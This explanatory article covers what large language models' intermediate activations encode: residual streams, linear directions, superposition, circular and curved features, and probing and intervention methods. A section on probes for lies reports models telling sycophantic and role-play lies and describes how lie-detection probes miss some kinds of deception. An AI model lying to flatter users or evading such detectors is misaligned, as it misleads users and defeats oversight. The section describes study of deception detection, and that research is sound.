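# What the intermediate activations of large language models encode

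## What an activation is and what it means to encode something

A large language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their replies by picking one of these words or fragments, adding it to the passage and running the program again. Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer computes the probabilities through a long series of intermediate lists of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these activations stand for.

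### From a sentence to a prediction

A good language model continues the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The example comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. It is a useful test because the answer depends on an animal that the sentence never names. The sizes below are for Qwen2.5-7B, a publicly downloadable model with about seven billion parameters.

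The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed list. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports a list of 151,643 regular tokens. Each word in the example is probably one token, so there are eleven tokens. The model looks up each token in a table, called the embedding, to get a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B the vector has 3,584 numbers, according to *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing by language models. At this point the vector for "webs" is the same as in any other sentence.

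The vectors then pass through 28 layers. Each token keeps one running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back to it, in two steps.

The attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, never the reverse. Each layer of this model has 28 attention heads, which work in parallel. For the token "is", a head computes a short vector called the query and compares it with another short vector, the key, from every token up to and including "is". It compares them by taking a dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The head divides each dot product by the square root of 128, the number of entries in each vector, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1. It then uses these weights to average another set of vectors, the values.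 One more matrix multiplication brings the average back to 3,584 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream of "is". If the weight on "webs" is large, this adds information about webs to the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

The feed-forward step, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token separately. It expands the 3,584 numbers to 18,944, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to 3,584. Each of the 18,944 hidden units is a neuron. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a model's neurons by multiplying this width by the number of layers, which gives about 530,000 for Qwen2.5-7B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes these layers as often retrieving facts, so a step from "spins webs" to "spider" could plausibly happen here.

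Write h₀ for a token's embedding, and aₖ and mₖ for what attention and the feed-forward step add in layer k. Leaving out some rescaling, the residual stream after layer k is

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (aₖ + mₖ).

The vector hₖ is the activation at layer k. This additive picture draws heavily on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them removes it.

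After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The model turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The token "8" should have the highest probability.

### How many numbers there are, and where they come from

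Recording the residual stream once after each layer gives 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 numbers per token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, perhaps a page and a half of English, produces about 100 million numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 200 megabytes, which is easy to store. This count excludes the neurons, which would add another 530,000 numbers per token, and the queries, keys and values inside the attention heads.

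Nobody chooses what any of these numbers should mean. During pre-training, the model reads a passage and, at each position, assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The training procedure computes the error, −log p, and adjusts the weights (the numbers in the matrices) slightly to reduce it. The Qwen team repeated this over 18 trillion tokens. The error depends only on the final probabilities, so training doesn't specify where layer 14 should put "spider", and the activations settle into whatever arrangement helps prediction.

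The Qwen team later fine-tuned its models on more than a million example responses, then used reinforcement learning, which scores whole answers for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. These training signals also apply to outputs and leave the intermediate numbers unlabelled. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Anthropic makes the same point about a family of word-linked patterns that its researchers found inside Claude and that nobody at the company had designed.

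### Present, readable, used

Saying that an activation "encodes" a concept can mean that information about the concept is present in it, that a simple method can read that information out, or that the model uses that information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the work on representation in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science in much the same way. The spider sentence can illustrate all three meanings.

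An activation contains information about something if the two vary together, so that knowing one narrows down the other. This is a weak condition. Baker and colleagues observe that a person's heart rate contains information about their excitement in this sense. The eleven embeddings of the spider sentence, taken together, contain information about "spider" before any layer has run, because they determine the sentence and the sentence determines the animal. An encrypted file contains its original text in a similar way. By a standard result in information theory, later layers cannot increase the information that the activations as a whole carry about the input. But the single vector for "is" starts with no information about the animal and has to receive it through attention.

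Information is readable if a simple method can extract it. Simple usually means linear. A linear method multiplies each of the 3,584 numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. A probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations, often does this. Information can also be present without being readable in this sense. In the classic example, signals leaving the retina contain what is needed to identify an object, but no linear rule can pick the object out until the brain has processed them further. A transformer's layers seem to do something similar. The Anthropic researchers applied a lens, a fixed map that turns an activation into a ranked list of words, and found "spider" in the readout at middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the insides of models, put the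 spider question to an open Qwen model and got "spiders" as the top entry in the readout. Whether information is readable depends on the method, so a failed reading does not prove that the information is absent.

A model uses information in an activation if that information affects what it computes next. To test this, an experimenter has to change the activation and watch the output, because reading the activation can't establish it. At every token of the spider sentence, the Anthropic researchers swapped the activation's component for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest alone. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". On 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, such swaps made the answer matching the new concept the model's top answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5.

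One objection to this experiment is that the "spider" component may already contain some "8", so that swapping the animal also swaps part of the answer. To check, the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which each swap worked. Swapping the animal took effect at layers about 17 percent earlier, which would be surprising if both swaps acted through the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had obtained a similar result with a different method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but when they replaced its internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento.

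In the spider sentence, the model used the representation that the lens read, but this is not always the case. In another experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model received a Spanish passage with one of four tasks: name the language, answer a question that depends on the language, continue the passage, or detect whether it switches language partway. The lens picked up "Spanish" in all four cases. Replacing it with "French" changed the answers to the first two tasks. For example, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted in the text. The results were similar across eight passages. The model can hardly continue a Spanish text without using the fact that it is Spanish,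 so it presumably relied on a different representation of the language from the one the lens picked up.

A model can also use information that a given tool does not detect. When the same model continued text with a fixed line width, it broke its lines at about the right column, but the lens showed no numbers. The model was using a character count that the lens could not read. When the researchers asked the model for the count directly, number words appeared in the readout, and altering them changed the answer.

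Showing that a model uses an activation doesn't settle what the activation represents. Baker and colleagues give the frog as an example. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the strike at prey, but they still debate exactly what that activity represents.

Some philosophers also require that a representation could be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 proposal, under which an activation pattern represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. The argument for the last requirement is that representations should explain failures as well as successes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies this argument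 to a small network that compares images of faces. When part of the network treats two different inputs as the same, it is natural to blame the wrong output on that misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* rejects the requirement because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success within a given task, so accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. Under either view, the possibility of error matters to anyone reading activations, because finding "spider" in an activation is evidence about the model's state, and the animal in question may not be a spider.

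### Earlier attempts to read networks

Barez and colleagues trace the question of what activations encode to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart discussed distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern across many units rather than a single unit. Hinton showed in the same year that networks can learn such patterns from data. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman reduced the hidden states of a small network to a few dimensions and plotted their path as it processed a sentence word by word. By the mid-2010s researchers were inspecting single neurons by hand and finding some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers ran many probing studies, which tested whether a layer's activations could predict properties such as syntactic category, semantic role or sentence length. These studies showed what information could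 be read from the activations, but left largely unsettled which of it the networks used. Chris Olah and colleagues took a different approach in 2020 with their "Circuits" programme, which treated image-recognition networks as meaningful features connected by understandable algorithms. Work on transformers followed from 2021, and by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features automatically from models with billions of parameters.

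### What is missing

Neuroscientists can record only a small part of a living brain, but a researcher with access to a language model's weights can record every activation exactly, change any of them and run the same sentence again. Nobody yet has a tested procedure for translating the activation for any token at any layer into statements about concepts, with evidence that those statements are true of what the activation holds or of what the model does with it. Existing methods provide partial translations. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. A model may also rely on some things that people have no words for.

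We probably can't translate an activation by listing what each of the vector's 3,584 positions means, because, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, the whole residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose we replace every vector h with Rh, where R is a rotation. A layer that used to compute Vh from the stream can use the matrix VR⁻¹ instead, and it will compute VR⁻¹Rh, which is Vh again. If we also rotate everything the layers add to the stream, the model produces the same text from a different set of numbers. Individual positions therefore have no built-in meaning, and a concept in the residual stream has to correspond to some pattern across many positions. This argument doesn't apply to neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately and a rotation there would change the result.

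## How concepts are laid out in activation space

The simplest pattern that could stand for a concept is a direction, meaning a fixed vector in the same space as the activations. How far an activation extends along that vector would then measure how strongly the concept is present. The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models store concepts in this way. As a formula, an activation h is roughly

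h ≈ x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₙvₙ,

where each v is the direction of one feature and each x is that feature's strength. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives the word "Paris" as an example. Its activation could be a sum of directions for France, capital cities and art, but would be unlikely to include one for baseball.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives a reason to expect models to store features along directions. A transformer's layers consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so a neuron can detect a feature that lies along a direction with a single dot product. Extracting a feature from a more complicated arrangement would take several layers. This linearity concerns only how the model stores a feature, so the model can compute "spider" from "spins webs" nonlinearly and still store the result along a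 direction.

### Finding a direction by subtraction

A researcher can find the direction from Monday to Tuesday by running a model on twenty sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and averaging the activations at the word "Monday" in one layer. The researcher then repeats this with "Tuesday" in the same sentences and subtracts the first average from the second. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, which leaves a vector for the change of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) used differences of this kind to move activations from one day to another in three open models.

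The idea that language models represent concepts as directions is older than transformers. In 2013 researchers noticed that in word vectors from simpler language models, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen". This pattern was less general than it first appeared. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one.

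Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, ran a more careful version on LLaMA-2 7B. For each of 27 concepts, such as male to female, country to capital and English to French, they collected word pairs that differ only in that concept. They averaged the differences between the paired words' rows in the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token, and compared each pair's difference with the average of the others. For 26 concepts, the pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

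Park and colleagues also separated three claims that people often conflate when they call a concept linear: that the differences between word pairs share a direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector changes the concept without changing others. They proved that, under certain assumptions, one direction can satisfy all three. In the experiments, the French-to-Spanish direction computed from word pairs also distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male-to-female direction did not. For the prompt "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". As the researchers added more of a male-to-female vector to the activation, "queen" became the most likely word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

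The proof needs a special way of measuring angles. Training fixes only the output probabilities, and stretching the final activations and the unembedding vectors in ways that cancel out changes the angles without changing those probabilities. Whether two concepts lie at right angles therefore depends partly on how the researcher chooses to measure angles.

These results apply only to the last layer, where the activation is multiplied by the unembedding matrix, and Lee and colleagues warn against extending them to earlier layers. For those layers, researchers have tested individual concepts, and the results depend on how they define each concept. In a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time. When the probes instead classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move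 or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. In two larger models, other researchers found linear representations for relations between words that often occur together, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairings such as companies and their chief executives.

The survey distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. A single counterexample is enough to refute the strong form. Most papers that cite the hypothesis rely on the weak form, which is almost impossible to refute.

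### Fitting more features than dimensions

A space of 3,584 dimensions has room for only 3,584 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably needs to represent many more features than that. But the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition is the hypothesis that models use these directions to store more features than they have dimensions, with a small overlap between features.

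Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to do this. They trained networks to compress a list of numbers and then restore it. Each list x had n entries, which stood for n features. An entry was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplied the list by a matrix W to get a shorter list, h = Wx, and tried to recover the original with

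x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a list of offsets that the network learns. Column i of W is the direction for feature i. Training reduced the squared errors, giving more weight to features that the researchers had marked as important.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity, the fraction of the time each feature was zero. When the features were rarely zero, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

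Two features can share one dimension with little error if each is rarely active. Suppose that feature A points along +1 and feature B along −1. If only A is active, at strength 0.8, then h is 0.8. The network computes 0.8 for A and −0.8 for B, and ReLU changes the −0.8 to the correct value, 0. But if B is also active, at strength 0.5, then h is 0.3, and the network outputs 0.3 for A and 0 for B. If each feature is inactive 90% of the time and the two are independent, both are active only 1% of the time, so these errors add less to the loss than leaving out B would.

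This kind of error is called interference. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour, and the network learns a negative offset to remove some of that. Without the ReLU, the network could not filter out interference, and storing extra features would never be worthwhile. The networks also tended to put features at right angles if they occurred together and in opposite directions if they never did.

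Superposition would explain why many neurons in real models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers dispute how much of neurons' behaviour it accounts for, and Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### How much interference to expect

For a model with 3,584 dimensions, we can estimate the interference between two features by treating their directions as random vectors of length 1. If we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis, their inner product is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's 3,584 entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/3,584, and the inner product typically has size 1/√3584 ≈ 0.017.

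Suppose we read one feature by taking a dot product with its direction while 25 other features are active at strength 1. Each of them adds an error of about 0.017, positive or negative. Random errors partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of their number, to √25 × 0.017 ≈ 0.08. A feature of strength 1 then typically reads between 0.92 and 1.08 and an absent one reads close to zero, so a threshold of 0.5 almost always separates the two. A feature of strength 0.1 would be hard to tell from the noise. With 400 active features, the noise rises to about 0.33, and roughly 7% of absent features would cross the threshold. If the model stored 100,000 features, there would be about 7,000 false readings for a single token.

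Random directions are a simplifying assumption. Training could arrange the directions so that they overlap less than random ones, as it did in the toy models. It could also leave related concepts closer together, as in LLaMA-2, where the directions for verb forms overlapped with one another, as did those for pairs of languages. Researchers can also improve on a plain dot product. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives an example in which the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but a probe at right angles to the "happy" direction can read "cat" without interference from "happy". But when there are more features than dimensions, no set of linear probes can avoid interference for every feature at once.

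### Days and months on circles

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, need more than one dimension. Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, and seven points can have that arrangement on a circle but not on a straight line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They called a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could count as two separate features, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle can't, because each one restricts the other.

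Researchers used sparse autoencoders, a type of neural network, to break the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B into learned directions, then grouped the directions that pointed in similar ways. One group represented the days of the week and another the months of the year, each in calendar order around a circle.

To test whether models use the circles, researchers asked the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions right, so a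 model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

Llama-3.1-8B arranges months in a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

It is also unclear whether points between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle tracks time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They also had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the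 activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported that the ring of days in the activations closely matches a similar ring in the model's answers, with the answers changing smoothly along the ring. Gupta and colleagues saw smooth changes when they intervened close to the output. When they intervened in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed in steps, shifting little near each day and rapidly between days. They concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Days are already discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

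### A curve for counting characters

The number of characters in a line of text is closer to a continuous quantity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks this count when continuing text with a fixed line width. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly at every width. The task is difficult because the model receives tokens with no information about their length. It has to learn how long each token is, add up the lengths, infer the line width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

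When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of its variation took six dimensions. A linear probe on the activations after the second layer or so still accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count. They explain the curve as a compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for each count. A straight line would need very long vectors to keep neighboring counts, such as 41 and 42, distinguishable across the whole range, while separate dimensions would use up 150 of them. The curve keeps nearby counts apart with shorter vectors and far fewer dimensions.

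Attention heads in the first two layers build the curve together. Each head roughly estimates the character count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by about four, then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. The model stores the line width on a similar curve, at the tokens for line breaks. Other heads compare the two curves by using their query and key matrices to rotate one against the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is therefore largest when the line is nearly full, and this is when the head attends most to the previous line break. The model uses several such heads with different offsets because a single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

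Near the end of the model, the space left on the line and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91, meaning it ranked a random place with a break above a random place without one 91% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the activations. Erasing the six dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. In one prompt, the model had written 42 characters of a 50-character line and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit, so it predicted a break. Replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, in those six dimensions alone, changed that prediction. Inserting the characters "@@" into the prompt also disrupted the prediction,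 in a kind of optical illusion. These characters mark positions in files that list changes to computer code, and some counting heads attended to them instead of the line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried left the break as the top prediction.

This is unusually strong evidence that a model uses a curve, but it covers one task in one model, and the researchers could calculate the correct count for every token. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* used the same line-wrapping set-up on openly available models and also found features that respond most strongly around particular positions.

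### What a list of directions would leave out

Models may commonly represent concepts along curves in activation space. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports such curves for several concepts that vary smoothly, and finds that a model's descriptions of colour and temperature change predictably along them. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which examined how models represent their own predictions, concludes that purely linear representations are "often an inadequate abstraction".

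A list of directions could be accurate and still miss how the parts fit together. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the character count, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. Listing them would not show that they cover successive stretches of one quantity, or that the model compares that quantity with the line width by rotating a curve. But the researchers needed the features to find the curve. They had started with linear probes and made little progress, partly because they were testing for quantities that the model doesn't store separately.

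Straight directions can also mislead people trying to change a model's behaviour. When months lie on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from January to July is the centre, which corresponds to no month. But fitting a curve can suggest meaningful values where the model has none, as seems to have happened with the days of the week.

A model that stores something on a curve may not use the whole curve for every computation. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that a Qwen model represents numbers on a curve but compares them along a single direction. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on a minimal attention model that finds the largest number so far in a sequence. One direction may be enough to order the numbers, while the rest of the curve helps to tell them apart. A description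 that included only that direction would leave out how the model identifies the number it has found.

Nobody knows how much of a model's content is curved. Engels and colleagues found few circles that they could interpret, and could not say whether others were rare or their method had missed them. The curve-fitting methods in *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, work only for concepts with ordered values, such as days and years, and can't yet be applied to concepts without a natural order, such as animals.

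## Telling what can be read out from what the model uses

To test whether a concept lies along some direction, a researcher can train a probe to read the concept from activations, or change the activations along that direction and see how the output changes. Both methods can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They collect a few thousand statements, label each one 1 for true or 0 for false, run the model on it and record the activation h at the last token in one chosen layer. They set part of the collection aside and fit a logistic regression, the standard linear probe, to the rest:

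p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The vector w has one weight for each entry of h, and b is a single offset. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the statement is true. Fitting means adjusting w and b until the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels. A simpler version, the mass-mean probe, needs no fitting. Its w is the average activation for one label minus the average for the other. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, includes both kinds of probe.

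The researcher then tests the probe on the statements they set aside. This step is essential because a flat boundary in 3,584 dimensions can almost always separate 3,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random.

Researchers often report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure of ranking that Gurnee and colleagues used for line breaks. If a probe scores two true statements 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms at the threshold its user picks.

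### Nearly everything about the prompt is present

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer almost never gives two different prompts the same final activation at the last token. A successful probe is therefore less impressive than it would be if the activation could easily have lacked the information.

The proof treats the distance between the two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. For the smooth functions that make up a transformer, this distance is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. It also shows that ordinary training can't move the weights into that set. Someone could still build an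 exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

The proof treats activations as exact numbers, but computers round them, so the researchers also looked for collisions in real models. They counted two activations as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

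They then recovered prompts from activations. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so their algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces it. It then does the same for each later token, using the tokens already recovered. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average. The method needs the activations at every position in a layer. The last activation alone should be enough in principle, but nobody has an efficient way to recover the prompt from it. So a company that stores a full layer of activations is in effect storing its users' text.

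Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a probe never fails because the information is missing. Their result also makes a probe's success less informative. If the last activation determines the prompt, it also determines the number of vowels in the prompt and whether a French translation would be longer. Hewitt and Liang (2019) had already pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from an activation that preserves its input. We therefore learn very little about how the model organises information from finding that it is present.

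### Separating the probe's work from the model's

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word was from the activations of ELMo, an older, recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label.

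A linear probe on ELMo's activations scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the more flexible one, so the flexible probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered that probe's score on random labels to 80.6% and barely affected its score on parts of speech.

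Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify from it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects to the control task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible probe only has to memorise each word's label. A low score therefore shows that a probe is bad at memorising words, but it could still compute the answer in other ways instead of reading it from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description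 Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be described using a probe, which penalises complex probes. Neither approach has settled how complex a probe should be. Linear probes remain the usual choice because they are less able to compute the answer themselves.

### Probes for lies

Even a linear probe can detect something that only accompanies the concept in its training data. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's honest answers and lies about 12 facts in each of three subjects. A probe trained on history had an AUROC of 1.000 on geography and science. But every lie came from a prompt that invited the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. As the paper acknowledges, the probe may have detected the game rather than the lying. A fairer test would also include honest answers given during role-play and lies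 told outside it.

Larger studies have found that lie detectors generalize to some kinds of lie but not others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on, and probes for five types of true and false statement worked well on one another's data. Those probes did not detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on "expectation-inverted" lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it usually ranked true and false statements in the wrong order.

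A single probe trained on all the categories together did well on all of them, so the model had a shared direction for truth that the narrower probes had missed. Probes also carried over between ordinary statements and sycophancy better in base models, which have had only pre-training, than in chat models. Later training seems to have made the model's representations of the two less similar. If so, a probe fitted before that training could stop working after it.

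Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, doubt that a single detector is the right goal. Their best universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception would have improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because they chose those probes after seeing the test results. The wording of the instructions that produced the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Such detectors also raised false alarms on honest answers. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it.

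When a probe fails on new data, the reason may be that no linear probe could succeed there. *Beyond Liars' Bench* tests this by training a fresh probe on half of each test set and scoring it on the other half. If the fresh probe does well and the original does badly, the information is linearly readable in the new data, but the original probe learned the wrong direction for it.

### Removing what a probe reads

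None of these checks shows whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing it. They trained a linear probe for some property and took out the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

After one probe's direction is removed, a new probe can often still detect the property, so they removed the new probe's direction too and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well the model predicted words from the altered activations. Removing any directions might hurt the model's predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

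They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides. The figures below are percentages.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction before | Word prediction after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
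| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could tell from BERT's activations where phrases begin, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it a lot, far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing each one. The result for grammatical relations is less convincing because removing them took 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions was almost as destructive.

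In these runs BERT could see the word it was predicting. With the word hidden, its accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about phrase starts lowered it to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries only slightly in this layer, or use them mainly in earlier layers.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) notes that repeatedly removing probe directions also makes random changes to the activation. Two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, remove the target information more selectively.

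### Three interventions on a three-number activation

Amnesic probing is a form of ablation, which removes something from an activation. Steering adds something to it, and patching copies something in from another run. For a direction v of length 1, the new activations are:

- ablation: h − (v·h)v
- steering: h + αv, where α sets the strength
- patching from run A into run B: h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

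Researchers can also patch a whole component. To find where a model recalls the locations of landmarks, they run it on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save one component's activation and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component probably matters for the recall.

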